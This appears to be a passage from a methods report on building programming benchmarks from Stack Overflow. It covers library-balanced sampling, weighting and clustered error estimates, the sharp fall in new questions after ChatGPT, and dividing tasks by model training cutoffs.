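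Alebachew and colleagues observed informally that the models tended to score well on questions about using a function and badly on questions about configuration or connecting several systems. They did not classify the questions. The low scores might reflect missing information as much as a lack of skill.

Error logs are often incomplete too, because askers may paste only the last line or post a screenshot, which a text-only benchmark can't use. Other users can ask for the full message in a comment, and the person who writes the accepted answer may rely on the reply. A model that receives only the question doesn't see that reply.

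Benchmark makers can restore some of this context by adding details that the asker gave in comments before the accepted answer appeared, leaving out any comment that reveals the solution. They can also tell the model when the question was posted and which library version was current then, since PyPI keeps the release dates. The asker may have used a different version, because many programmers work with older releases.

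## How can a sample avoid being dominated by a few popular libraries?

A few libraries account for most library use on Stack Overflow, so a random sample of Python questions mostly tests how well a model uses pandas, numpy and a handful of others. Benchmark makers can instead aim for a set number of questions per library. This gives a better measure of performance on less common libraries, but the average score no longer reflects how well a model handles the mix of questions that programmers typically ask.

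### How uneven the archive is

*The Dynamics of Innovation in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Mészáros and Wachs, 2024) extracted import statements from millions of Stack Overflow posts in 12 programming languages. In Python, the most popular 7% of libraries account for 90% of imports. The counts include modules that come with Python, such as os and sys, and some names that may not be real libraries, since 15% matched neither PyPI nor the standard library.

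Library use was highly concentrated in all 12 languages. New libraries keep appearing, but at a falling rate per post, so most new posts import a library that earlier posts had already used. *An Empirical Study on How the Developers Discussed about Pandas Topics* (2022) covers 236,711 posts with tags related to pandas, a single library.

In proportional sampling, each library's share of the sample matches its share of the pool, and a simple random draw does this on average. At PinTrace's rate of 1,000 tasks from about 406,000 candidates, a library with 200 candidate posts would get half a task on average, and most samples would not include it.

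### How PinTrace balances its sample

Wang and colleagues therefore used balanced sampling, which gives each library a similar target whatever its share of the archive. For N tasks and K libraries, the procedure has three steps:

1. Set a target of about N/K posts for each library.
2. Pick posts for each library until it reaches its target or has no posts left. The procedure is "greedy", meaning that it makes the best available choice at each step and doesn't go back to revise earlier ones. It can't pick the same post for two libraries.
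3. If the sample is still too small, add the posts that do most to help libraries below their targets.

Suppose a pool has 900 posts about pandas, 90 about the requests library and 10 about paramiko (a library for logging in to remote computers). Each post imports only one of these libraries. The target for a sample of 60 is 20 posts per library. Pandas and requests have enough posts, but paramiko has only 10, which leaves 10 places unfilled.

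The third step can't help here because no unused post imports paramiko. If the program fills the empty places at random, about nine go to pandas, which has 880 of the 950 remaining posts. The final sample would have about 29 posts on pandas, 21 on requests and 10 on paramiko. This is much more even than the pool, but pandas ends up well above its target because there were too few paramiko posts.

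### Why pandas still appears in 142 tasks

PinTrace has 1,000 tasks and 267 libraries, so its target should have been just under four tasks per library. The five most common libraries far exceed that: pandas appears in 142 tasks, numpy in 123, Django in 88, Flask in 61 and requests in 56. None of the other 262 appears in more than 26.

One possible reason is that many answers import several libraries. A post chosen for a rare library also adds to the count for pandas if its code imports both. In PinTrace, 464 tasks import at least two libraries and 131 import at least three. Across all tasks, there are at least 1,595 library appearances, or about six per library, so some overshoot was inevitable.

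The five most common libraries appear 470 times in total, about 450 more than their combined targets. The tasks contain roughly 600 imports beyond the first in each, so shared imports could explain the whole excess only if three-quarters of these additional imports were of the same five libraries. Some of this overlap is likely, because people often use numpy with pandas, and code that uses an add-on for Django or Flask usually imports the framework too. But if shared imports were the only cause, nearly all of the 142 pandas tasks would also import another library, which is hard to believe because many questions about tables need only pandas.

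The other likely reason is that rare libraries run out of posts, as in the small example. If 100 of the 267 libraries had a single suitable post each, they would leave about 270 places to fill. Once every library below its target has run out, all the remaining posts tie under the rule in the third step. Wang and colleagues don't describe how they break such ties, but a random choice would favour the libraries with the most posts.

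Both causes probably contribute. Counting the tasks in the released dataset that import only pandas would help check this. If shared imports explain the excess, there should be about four such tasks; dozens would suggest that the procedure filled empty places with pandas posts. Comparing each library's count in the sample with its count in the pool would also show which libraries had run out of posts.

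A team can prevent the overshoot by setting a maximum as well as a target for each library. The program would skip any post that took a library over its maximum, even if the post also counted toward a rarer library's target. The sample might then be smaller than planned, and it would lose some realistic tasks that combine a rare library with a common one.

### Does any library dominate?

Wang and colleagues conclude from the counts that balanced sampling "prevents any single library from dominating the dataset". This is true in the sense that pandas, the most common library, appears in only 14% of tasks. Library use is also much more even in the sample than in the archive. The top 7% of the sample's libraries (19 of 267) account for at most 52% of library appearances, compared with the 90% that Mészáros and Wachs found for Python as a whole. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the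 archive figure includes the standard library and a long list of rarely used names.

But Wang and colleagues support the claim by noting that 262 libraries have at most 26 tasks each, which leaves out the five libraries that appear most often. Those five make up about 29% of library appearances, and pandas has 38 times its target. They could appear in up to 470 tasks, though the true number is lower because some tasks import two or more of them. The paper's discussion of limitations is more cautious, and says that the questions still favour "high-activity libraries".

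The imbalance matters for PinTrace because models often specify the same version of a library regardless of the task. About 75% of the version numbers they gave for requests were 2.31.0, which has a known vulnerability. A second task about requests therefore adds little information.

Django has a noticeable effect on the security results. Of the 6,378 vulnerable versions that Wang and colleagues recorded when they asked for a version beside each import, 400 were Django 6.0.1. Most of these were probably recorded because the study assigned the latest release when a model's answer gave no version, since 6.0.1 is newer than most of the models' training data. With four Django tasks instead of 88, this release would have affected the results much less.

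### Other ways to divide the questions

Shah and colleagues weighted StackEval's languages using a developer survey, which reflects how many people use each language today. The archive reflects questions asked since 2008, so it is a worse guide to current use, especially for languages that were popular ten years ago. However, the weights apply only to languages, so pandas can still dominate the Python questions.

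Shah and colleagues also report that models were noticeably less accurate on more complex and niche questions. If so, an average weighted towards popular technologies will overestimate how well a model handles less popular ones.

Lai and colleagues used quota sampling for DS-1000, which means that they fixed the number of questions to draw for each library in advance.

| Library | Random draw | Questions kept | Problems after rewriting |
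|---|---|---|---|
| pandas | 1,000 | 100 | 291 |
| numpy | 1,000 | 97 | 220 |
| Matplotlib | 1,000 | 111 | 155 |
| scikit-learn | 500 | 46 | 115 |
| SciPy | 500 | 58 | 106 |
| TensorFlow | 250 | 17 | 45 |
| PyTorch | 250 | 22 | 68 |

Manual selection kept 7% to 12% of each library's questions, which roughly preserved the original quotas. The proportions changed more in the rewriting stage, when Lai and colleagues made altered versions of many questions so that a model could not pass by recalling the original answer. Pandas rose from 22% of the original questions to 29% of the final problems, while Matplotlib (a library for drawing charts) fell from 25% to 16%. Of the 162 versions deliberately made harder, 79 are for Pandas and none are for Matplotlib. Anyone comparing scores between the two libraries should first separate out these harder versions.

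StackRepoQA has the most even allocation, at seven to ten questions per project. Alebachew and colleagues chose the minimum of seven with a power analysis, which calculates how many observations a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. They added up to three more per project in case some turned out to be unrelated. Projects average 9.8 questions, and each makes up less than 1% of the dataset.

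The minimum excluded 286 of the 420 projects, so StackRepoQA is well balanced across projects that people ask about fairly often but contains nothing about the others. PinTrace keeps rare libraries, but it has too few tasks on each one to produce a reliable score for that library.

### Two averages from the same results

The earlier pool of 900, 90 and 10 posts also shows how much the choice of average can matter. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of the pandas questions, 60% of the requests questions and 30% of the paramiko questions.

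For the same set of model answers, the equal-library average is (80 + 60 + 30) / 3, or 56.7%. The usage-weighted average weights each accuracy by the library's share of the pool, which gives 0.90 × 80 + 0.09 × 60 + 0.01 × 30, or 77.7%.

The usage-weighted average estimates how often the model will be right on a question drawn at random from the pool. It is more useful to a company that wants to know how many of its programmers' everyday questions an assistant can handle, provided those questions are similar to the ones in the pool. The equal-library average estimates how well the model does on a typical library, which is more useful for finding gaps in its knowledge. A team that works mainly with paramiko could not tell from either average that the model gets 70% of paramiko questions wrong.

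The choice can also change which model ranks first. Suppose a second model scores 78% on pandas, 70% on requests and 60% on paramiko. Its usage-weighted average is 77.1%, slightly below the first model's 77.7%, but its equal-library average is 69.3%, almost 13 points higher than the first model's. If a benchmark reports only one of these averages, the ranking of the two models depends on its sampling plan.

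In a partly balanced sample like PinTrace, popular libraries have less weight than in the archive but much more than they would if every library counted equally. The sample's plain average therefore doesn't exactly measure performance on either the archive's mix of questions or an equal mix of libraries.

Usage weights also depend on whose usage they measure. *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation* (2022) counted the Python files on GitHub that import each library and found about 21.0 million for numpy, 5.9 million for pandas and 2.8 million for requests. In *Empirical Evaluation of AI-Assisted Software Package Selection* (2025), numpy appears in 22.5% of 798,669 Python scripts, while pandas is not in the top ten. In PinTrace, pandas is ahead of numpy.

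Part of the difference may be that people ask more questions per use about some libraries than others. For the model in the example, Stack Overflow weights of 900 to 90 give an average of 78.2% across pandas and requests, while the GitHub counts give 73.5%. A benchmark's makers should therefore state where their weights come from.

### Reweighting a balanced sample

A team that has drawn a balanced sample can still estimate the usage-weighted average by giving each question a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. This method, called inverse probability weighting, makes each sampled question represent the similar ones left out.

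Suppose the team draws ten questions about each library in the example:

| Library | Posts in pool | Sampled | Chance of selection | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pandas | 900 | 10 | 1 in 90 | 90 |
| requests | 90 | 10 | 1 in 9 | 9 |
| paramiko | 10 | 10 | certain | 1 |

If the model gets eight, six and three questions right, the weighted total is 8 × 90 + 6 × 9 + 3 × 1, or 777. The weights of all 30 questions add up to 1,000, so the weighted average is 77.7%.

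Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because pandas makes up 90% of the weighted score but the sample has only ten pandas questions. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in an estimate, is about 11.5 percentage points, compared with about 7.6 for a simple random sample of 30. A common approximation in survey statistics divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. It shows that the 30 weighted questions give only about as much precision as 12 equally weighted ones.

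The random sample does worse on the equal-library average. It has a 74% chance of containing no paramiko questions, in which case it can't produce that average. The balanced sample estimates it with a standard error of about 8.2 points. Even so, three correct answers out of ten are weak evidence about paramiko. If those ten posts represent the wider range of problems people have with the library, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

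Setting targets in proportion to the square root of each library's post count is a useful compromise. In the example, this gives 21 questions on pandas, seven on requests and two on paramiko. The standard error of the usage-weighted average falls to about 8.0 points, close to that of a random sample. The standard error of the equal-library average rises to about 12.8 points, because that average depends heavily on the two paramiko questions.

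PinTrace is harder to reweight because a post's chance of selection depends on every library it imports and on which posts the program has already picked. A researcher with the pool and the sampling program could estimate these chances by running the program thousands of times in different random orders and counting how often it picks each post. A simpler method is to group the tasks by the combination of libraries they import and weight each group by its share of the pool, though many groups would contain only one or two tasks.

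Reweighting can't make up for projects or libraries that had no chance of being selected. No weights can make StackRepoQA represent the 286 projects it dropped, or DS-1000 represent Python libraries beyond the seven it covers.

### Questions about the same library are not independent

The standard errors above are valid only if a model's results on questions about the same library are independent. But a model that has learned an outdated version of a library may fail many questions about it for the same reason. Statisticians call such a group of questions a cluster, and ignoring clusters usually makes a benchmark result look more precise than it is.

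*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. The calculation starts with the square of the average score's ordinary standard error. For each pair of questions in the same cluster, it multiplies one score's difference from the overall average by the other's. The product is positive when both scores are above average or both are below it. The calculation adds up these products, counting each pair twice, divides the sum by the square of the number of questions, and adds the result to the squared standard error. The square root of this total is the clustered standard error.

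The adjustment can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points with the adjustment for clustering and 0.44 without it. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86. On RACE-H, another reading test, the adjustment raised the standard error by only about 10%. None of these tests is about programming, so the effect for software libraries could be larger or smaller.

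*GYROval* (2026) cites a simpler formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish that is useful for planning a benchmark. Clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the average number of questions in a cluster and ρ (rho) is the correlation between scores in the same cluster. With six questions per library and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.25, so 1,000 questions would be equivalent to 800 independent ones.

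PinTrace's clusters vary widely in size, and the large ones matter most. A library appearance picked at random belongs to a library with, on average, at least 33 tasks. Using 33 in the formula gives a factor of 2.6, so the 1,000 tasks would be equivalent to only about 385 independent ones. This estimate is rough because the correlation is assumed and many tasks belong to more than one cluster. It suggests that a more even sample could give a much more precise result with the same number of questions.

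Whether to treat libraries as clusters depends on how the team chose them and what it wants to claim. DS-1000 covers seven libraries. If the claim is only about performance on those seven, they are fixed strata, and random error comes only from the choice of questions within each. If the claim is about data-science libraries as a whole, the sample contains only seven libraries, however many pandas questions are added.

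Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns against the method for small benchmarks and recommends a Bayesian model that estimates each cluster's accuracy together with the overall average.

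Seven libraries are too few. Alebachew and colleagues tested models on questions from 49 projects, which is close to the usual minimum. They analyzed the scores with a mixed-effects model, which gives each project and each question its own baseline, so that some projects can be harder than others without every low score counting as independent evidence.

DS-1000 also has clusters within each library, made up of rewritten versions of the same original question. A model that misunderstands the original may fail all of them. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can account for this with a bootstrap, which estimates random error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. *evalci* draws whole clusters, so each original question would be included or left out together with all its versions.

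Scoring each library separately also means that some differences between models will appear by chance. If two equally good models were compared on 267 libraries, with enough questions on each for a standard 5% significance test, about 13 libraries would show a significant difference. *evalci* can compare models on each subset of a benchmark and correct for the number of comparisons. PinTrace has only about four tasks for most of its libraries, which is too few to rank models on each one, but it could rank them on larger groups such as web frameworks.

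## How far has the supply of new questions fallen, and which questions remain?

Programmers asked 969 questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, compared with 207,169 in March 2014, the site's busiest month. Recent questions tend to be harder than older ones and cover a different mix of topics, so a benchmark built from them differs from an older one in more than its dates.

### The monthly counts

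Anyone can count new questions with a short query in the Stack Exchange Data Explorer. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the results as of 24 October 2026, and PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives those from early August. The table's figures for 2022 and 2024 come from *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), and those for 2025 come from Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall*.

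| Month | Earlier report | August 2026 query | October 2026 query |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | | 207,204 | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 108,563 | | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 25,566 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,862 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | | 1,442 | 1,175 |
| August 2026 | | | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | | | 969 |

Another 808 questions had arrived by 24 October, which would put that month at about 1,000.

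The annual totals in the August query peak at 2,183,926 questions in 2016, then fall to 1,336,266 in 2022, 788,512 in 2023, 398,648 in 2024 and 108,981 in 2025. The 2025 total is smaller than that of an average month in 2016. The first seven months of 2026 added 12,322 questions, which Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026) compares with about two days of questions in 2016.

Some published figures are too low because they cover only part of a month. In early 2026, Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* reported about 300 questions a month. That was probably the count for the first few days of January, since PPC Land later reported 2,910 for the full month.

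### Why the counts change

The count of questions posted in July 2026 was 1,442 in early August, 1,304 in mid-August according to Huxiu, and 1,175 in late October. The query leaves out deleted questions, and the site's automatic clean-up rules apply nine days, 30 days and a year after posting. The count for a new month therefore keeps falling for at least a year.

The count of questions from December 2024, for example, fell by 30% between the earlier report and August 2026. By then every question from that month was more than a year old, and the count dropped by only 23 more by October. The questions from September 2026 were less than two months old when Cornelißen's figures were taken from the database. If they also lose 30%, about 680 will remain. As PPC Land points out, the real decline since 2014 is probably steeper than the counts suggest, because the old months have already lost their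 deleted questions.

Other monthly counts rose between August and October, which deletion can't explain. The count for December 2025 went from 3,314 to 4,166, and the count for June 2026 went from 1,076 to 1,705. Users may have restored deleted questions, or the company may have changed which posts the database stores as questions. Cornelißen notes that the counts depend on the date of the query but gives no cause for the increases.

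These changes make comparisons between neighbouring months unreliable. In the August data, the question count for July 2026 was 34% above June's, which raised the possibility that the decline was levelling off, but in the October data it is 31% below. Comparisons over longer periods are more reliable, although both counts should come from the same query. The fall from December 2024 to December 2025 is 81.5% in the August data and 76.7% in the October data.

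Deletion matters less for a benchmark that requires an accepted answer, because the automatic rules spare such questions.

### The decline before ChatGPT

The number of new questions per month fell by 47% from March 2014 to November 2022, or about 0.6% a month on average. From then until September 2026 it fell by 99.1%, or nearly 10% a month.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014. The best single month was in that year, but the annual total of new questions stayed above two million until 2017. It then fell to 1.76 million in 2019, recovered to 1.86 million in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and fell by 28% over the next two years. Much of the early decline therefore came shortly before ChatGPT was released.

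The usual explanation for this period is that the site treated newcomers badly. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, which found that 49% met an obstacle such as closure, no reply or an unexplained negative score. The archive itself may also have reduced the number of new questions, since people who find an existing answer have no reason to ask. Neither explains the timing of the collapse. If questions had kept falling at the 2020–2022 rate of about 15% a year, Stack Overflow would have received roughly 58,000 in September 2026.

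### How much of the fall did ChatGPT cause?

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, used difference-in-differences, which compares the change on Stack Overflow with the change on similar sites over the same weeks. They did so because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. If posts fell by 30% on Stack Overflow and 10% on the other sites, the relative fall would be 1 − 0.70/0.90, or 22%.

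The researchers chose four comparison sites where they expected ChatGPT to have less effect:

- Mathematics and MathOverflow, two Stack Exchange sites for university-level and research-level mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled badly at the time.
- The Russian-language version of Stack Overflow, because OpenAI didn't officially offer ChatGPT in Russia.
- Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, for the same reason.

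They counted weekly posts, questions and answers combined, from January 2022 to May 2023. Their model uses the logarithm of each site's weekly posts and controls for permanent differences between sites and for events that affected all of them in a given week. The estimated additional change on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, β, was −0.163, which corresponds to a fall of 1 − e^(−0.163), or 15%.

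This 15% is an average over the first six months, when many programmers had not yet started using ChatGPT. The researchers also estimated the effect week by week, and by the end of April 2023 it had settled at about 25%.

The abstract of the preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), gives the average decline, 16%, while the published abstract gives the final decline, 25%. Both versions contain an average of about 15% or 16% and a final level of about 25%. The averages differ slightly because of changes in method, such as the preprint's longer period before ChatGPT and its separate time trend for each site. Later papers often cite only the 25%.

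Questions alone fell by about 10% on average, not 25%, and this fall was statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. A benchmark maker estimating how many new questions ChatGPT prevented in the first six months should use the smaller figure, with a wide margin of error.

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound, since ChatGPT probably took some posts from the comparison sites too. They decided not to extend the analysis beyond May 2023. Capable models had become available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics, so the four sites no longer showed what would have happened without AI. The study therefore says nothing precise about the much larger fall since then.

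Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object to the comparison itself because it attributes to ChatGPT the effects of anything else that affected only Stack Overflow. They also list a study by Xue and colleagues that compared groups within Stack Overflow and found an average decline of 14%, although an earlier version found only 2.6%.

Questions also fell on Ethereum Stack Exchange, a sister site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain, from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. AI assistants may not be the only cause. According to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026), questions had already dropped by 64% during the 2018–2020 slump in cryptocurrency prices, and another slump came in 2022–2023. The site's data alone can't show how much of the later decline came from the second slump and how much from the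 arrival of assistants.

These objections leave the size of the early effect on Stack Overflow as a whole uncertain. They are less persuasive for the period up to 2026, because no known trend from before ChatGPT was nearly fast enough to reduce the number of new questions by 99% in under four years.

### Reddit kept its questions

Although new questions on Stack Overflow have collapsed, people still seem to ask each other for help on Reddit. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, compared posting after ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier. Questions fell on Stack Overflow, and daily visits fell by about 12%, but posts in Reddit's developer communities showed no detectable decline. Burtch and colleagues suggest that Reddit's stronger social ties protected it.

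Ibrahim and Zaki studied a wider range of subjects. They compared 26 Reddit communities for factual advice, including ones on law, personal finance and technical support, with 90 for hobbies such as knitting and houseplants. Posts asking for advice rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities between the six months from December 2021 and the same months a year later. The increase wasn't statistically significant, but the result rules out a decline of more than 3.4%.

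They then repeated the calculation for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when ChatGPT could have had no effect. Some types of community appeared to change by as much as published studies had attributed to AI. Communities for idle curiosity, for example, fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been falling by about 18% a year.

Steady totals could also hide a decline in human posts if AI-written ones had replaced them. Ibrahim and Zaki used an AI-writing detector to estimate that, by 2024–2025, the share of AI-written posts had risen only two to three percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. That difference is too small to hide even the smallest fall that earlier research had reported for Reddit, which was 8.3%.

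Most of these communities have nothing to do with programming, and the main comparison ends in May 2023. The study is good evidence against a general decline in asking people for help, but it doesn't show where Stack Overflow's programmers went.

### The remaining questions are harder

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, analysed 662,894 questions tagged "python" from November 2020 to November 2025 and measured difficulty in two ways.

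For the first measure, four trained people used an existing set of criteria to label 324 questions as basic, intermediate or advanced. All four agreed on 124 of them, and these became the standard for checking a language model that applied the same criteria. The model then labelled 30 randomly chosen questions for each day of the study, 54,600 in total. By late 2025, 30 a day was probably close to every Python question posted on the site.

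| Level | Before ChatGPT | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33.5% | 6.7% |
| Intermediate | 53.3% | 35.1% |
| Advanced | about 15% | 53.8% |

The figures for basic and intermediate questions before ChatGPT are two-year averages, which is one reason the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.

The second measure, cyclomatic complexity, counts the decision points in a piece of code, such as conditions and loops. A script that runs straight from top to bottom has the lowest score, and each "if" adds one. Han and colleagues calculated it for every question that contained code. The weekly average was stable in the year before ChatGPT's release and rose afterwards.

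Both measures suggest that questions became harder, but the size of the change differs between them. Across the 13 programming languages with enough code to analyse, average complexity ended only about 4.9% above its earlier trend, while the share of advanced Python questions more than tripled. A question can be hard without having more branches in its code, since a short configuration file can cause a very hard problem. But the AI annotator may also exaggerate the shift. It was tested on clear cases on which four people agreed, so its accuracy on borderline questions is less certain. The text may also sound more advanced if askers now use AI to write their questions. A second language model gave similar results, so an error peculiar to one model is less likely.

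Burtch and colleagues had already found that questions had become more complex by March 2023, but they used a cruder measure, the frequency of words of six or more letters. In the same period, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found almost no change in votes. The two findings are compatible because readers vote for useful questions, and many useful questions are easy.

The number of advanced questions can fall even as their share rises. If Python questions fell at the same rate as questions on the whole site, there were about 38 in December 2025 for every 1,000 in November 2022. About 21 of these would be advanced, down from 150, and fewer than three would be basic, down from 335. Advanced questions would have fallen by about 86% and basic ones by about 99%.

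The Ethereum study describes the questions posted since 2022 as a "filtered sample" of needs that assistants did not meet. Some people surely still post without trying an assistant first. But a model that fails many of the remaining questions may still handle most everyday programming problems, because people no longer post many of the problems that assistants solve. Harder questions, as well as memorisation of older ones, could explain why models score lower on recent material.

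### Which topics and languages lost most

Common topics lost a larger share of their questions than rare ones did. Han and colleagues used a program to sort the Python questions into 50 topics by their wording. Before ChatGPT's release, the ten most common topics, which included loops, numpy and collecting data from web pages, made up about 35% of questions. The ten rarest, which included the testing tool pytest and the data system Kafka, made up about 8%. After its release, the common topics' share fell and the rare topics' share rose. The researchers found no similar shift when they ran the same analysis on 2019 to 2022.

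This is probably because language models learned most about the topics with the most examples. Han and colleagues go further and conclude that easy questions declined almost entirely within well-covered topics. Their figures support this only weakly. The downward trend in the share of basic questions steepened by 0.13 percentage points a week for the most common tags and by 0.11 for the rarest. The second change wasn't statistically significant, but the rarest tags have far fewer questions, so any estimate for them is less precise.

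New topics can also grow while the site shrinks. The tag for OpenAI's API rose from 0.008% of tag use before ChatGPT to 0.150% afterwards.

Burtch and colleagues found large early declines in questions about Python, SQL, pandas and Django, and much smaller ones for Docker, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. Questions about the less affected tools often depend on the asker's own servers and settings, which aren't available to a chatbot unless the asker describes them.

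Programming languages show a similar pattern. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues examined 69 language tags and found some of the largest declines in questions for Python and JavaScript. Languages used in more GitHub projects tended to lose more questions, with a correlation of −0.45. Questions about CUDA, which programmers use to run calculations on graphics cards, may have increased slightly. Han and colleagues found declines for all 30 languages in their data, with a much larger fall for Python than for Prolog or Fortran.

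A random sample of questions from 2025 will contain a different mix of languages and libraries than a sample from 2020, even if both use the same filters. Balanced sampling can correct for this only if each library has enough recent questions.

### Fewer accepted answers and fewer experts

Questions with an accepted answer fell faster than questions overall. *ChatGPT vs LLaMA* (Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh, 2024) compared the five months before ChatGPT's release with the five months after it. Questions fell from 674,425 to 578,115 (14%), while those with an accepted answer fell from 212,775 to 157,187 (26%), reducing their share of all questions from 32% to 27%. The number of questions with no answer at all was about 249,000 in both periods.

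Both shares are well below the 51% for the whole archive, partly because many askers had only weeks or months to accept an answer. If the share were still 27% in September 2026, that month would supply about 260 questions with accepted answers across all programming languages, before any other filtering.

Researchers disagree about which users left first. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that, relative to the comparison sites, posts fell by about 8% among first-time authors, about 22% among authors with one to 100 earlier posts, and about 15% among those with more than 100. In the two more experienced groups, answers fell more than questions. Burtch and colleagues instead concluded from a rise in the average age of askers' accounts that newer users were the most likely to leave.

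The studies measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. A user can have an account for years without posting anything, and Burtch and colleagues looked only at people who asked questions. The loss of experienced answerers matters more for a benchmark's reference answers, since they write many of the answers that others accept.

On Ethereum Stack Exchange, the experts left before ChatGPT arrived, so AI can't have started that loss. Users with a reputation score of at least 10,000, earned mainly through upvotes on their posts, wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 but only 10.9% in 2022. The median wait for a first answer then rose from 3.35 hours to 12.83 hours by 2025, and AI may explain that increase.

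More recent reports describe the same loss of experts on Stack Overflow itself. *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'* (Amir, 2026) covers research that attributes the departure of expert contributors to AI. Huxiu says that users with high reputations are leaving at an increasing rate because AI-generated content makes their expertise less visible.

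### Stack Overflow's reply

The company disputes that it is dying. In a post on 29 October 2026, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), its senior vice-president of community wrote that critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". Programmers may now get an answer from an AI assistant that learned it from Stack Overflow, without visiting the site. The company has also opened a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI agents can share and check solutions.

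The post relies partly on the company's annual survey. According to the reply, 64% of respondents visit less often for simple questions, and developers also say they ask more advanced questions and use the site to check AI-generated answers. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports more than 30,000 respondents. People who have stopped using the site are probably less likely to take its survey, but the answers fit the shift that Han and colleagues measured.

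The reply is a convincing defence of the archive's usefulness, since question counts don't measure how many people read old answers or use them through an AI system. But it gives no reason to doubt the fall in new questions, and continued use of the archive doesn't provide benchmark makers with new ones.

The site has also changed what people may ask. Stack Overflow (2025) announced an experiment with open-ended questions, which users had previously closed as subjective or for lacking a single accepted solution. The site opened the experiment to all users on 19 February 2026 (Stack Overflow, 2026). People can now ask for recommendations and opinions, such as which of two libraries others prefer.

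Some of the roughly 1,000 questions a month may therefore have no correct answer to compare with a model's reply. An asker can accept the opinion they find most helpful, so requiring an accepted answer won't reliably remove these questions. A team that wants to compare 2026 with earlier years would have to identify and exclude them, by hand or with a language model.

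## How should questions be divided by date, and how many does each period need?

Researchers can sort questions into fixed calendar periods, split them at each model's training cutoff, or keep a rolling set refreshed with recent questions. With any of these methods, a reliable comparison between two periods requires several hundred questions from each. Stack Overflow still receives enough questions for that across all programming languages, but not for a single library.

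### Fixed calendar periods

PinTrace's 1,000 tasks come from six calendar years:

| Year | Tasks | Libraries | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 313 | 177 | Before LLM adoption |
| 2021 | 246 | 153 | Before LLM adoption |
| 2022 | 194 | 133 | Active LLM deployment |
| 2023 | 131 | 101 | Active LLM deployment |
| 2024 | 76 | 74 | Near the cutoff |
| 2025 | 40 | 49 | After the cutoff for most models |

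Wang and colleagues use the labels to show how likely a model is to have been trained on the questions, but they apply them inconsistently. Their text puts 2022 both in the years before "widespread LLM adoption" (2020–2022) and in the years of active deployment (2022–2024). Their table puts it only in active deployment and gives 2024 a separate label. Counting 2022 as before adoption raises the number of tasks in that group from 559 to 753. Nearly all of the 2022 questions were posted before ChatGPT was released.

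Reporting each year separately avoids this problem, because readers can then group the years as they like. Another advantage of calendar periods is that every model answers the same questions. Their main weakness is that questions from the same period can be in one model's training data but not in another's.

### A split at each model's cutoff

The ten models in the PinTrace study have cutoffs spread over 21 months. The last column of this table estimates how many of the 1,000 tasks each model can't have seen, assuming that each year's tasks fall evenly across its months.

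| Model | Cutoff | Source of the date | Tasks after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | April 2024 | Model's own reply | 91 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | June 2024 | Model's own reply | 78 |
| Llama-4-Scout | August 2024 | Developer | 65 |
| Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B | December 2024 | Model's own reply | 40 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | January 2025 | Developer | 37 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | May 2025 | Developer | 23 |
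| DeepSeek-V3.2 | May 2025 | Model's own reply | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | Developer | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | January 2026 | Model's own reply | 0 |

The figures for the later cutoffs are probably too high, since the site received fewer and fewer questions as 2025 went on.

A question from March 2025 falls after the cutoff for six of these models. The other four may have been trained on it, unless their developers used an older copy of the archive or filtered the question out. The label "after the cutoff for most models" is accurate for most of 2025, but it doesn't show whether a question falls after a particular model's cutoff. PinTrace ends on 1 January 2026, so it has few or no unseen questions for models with more recent cutoffs.

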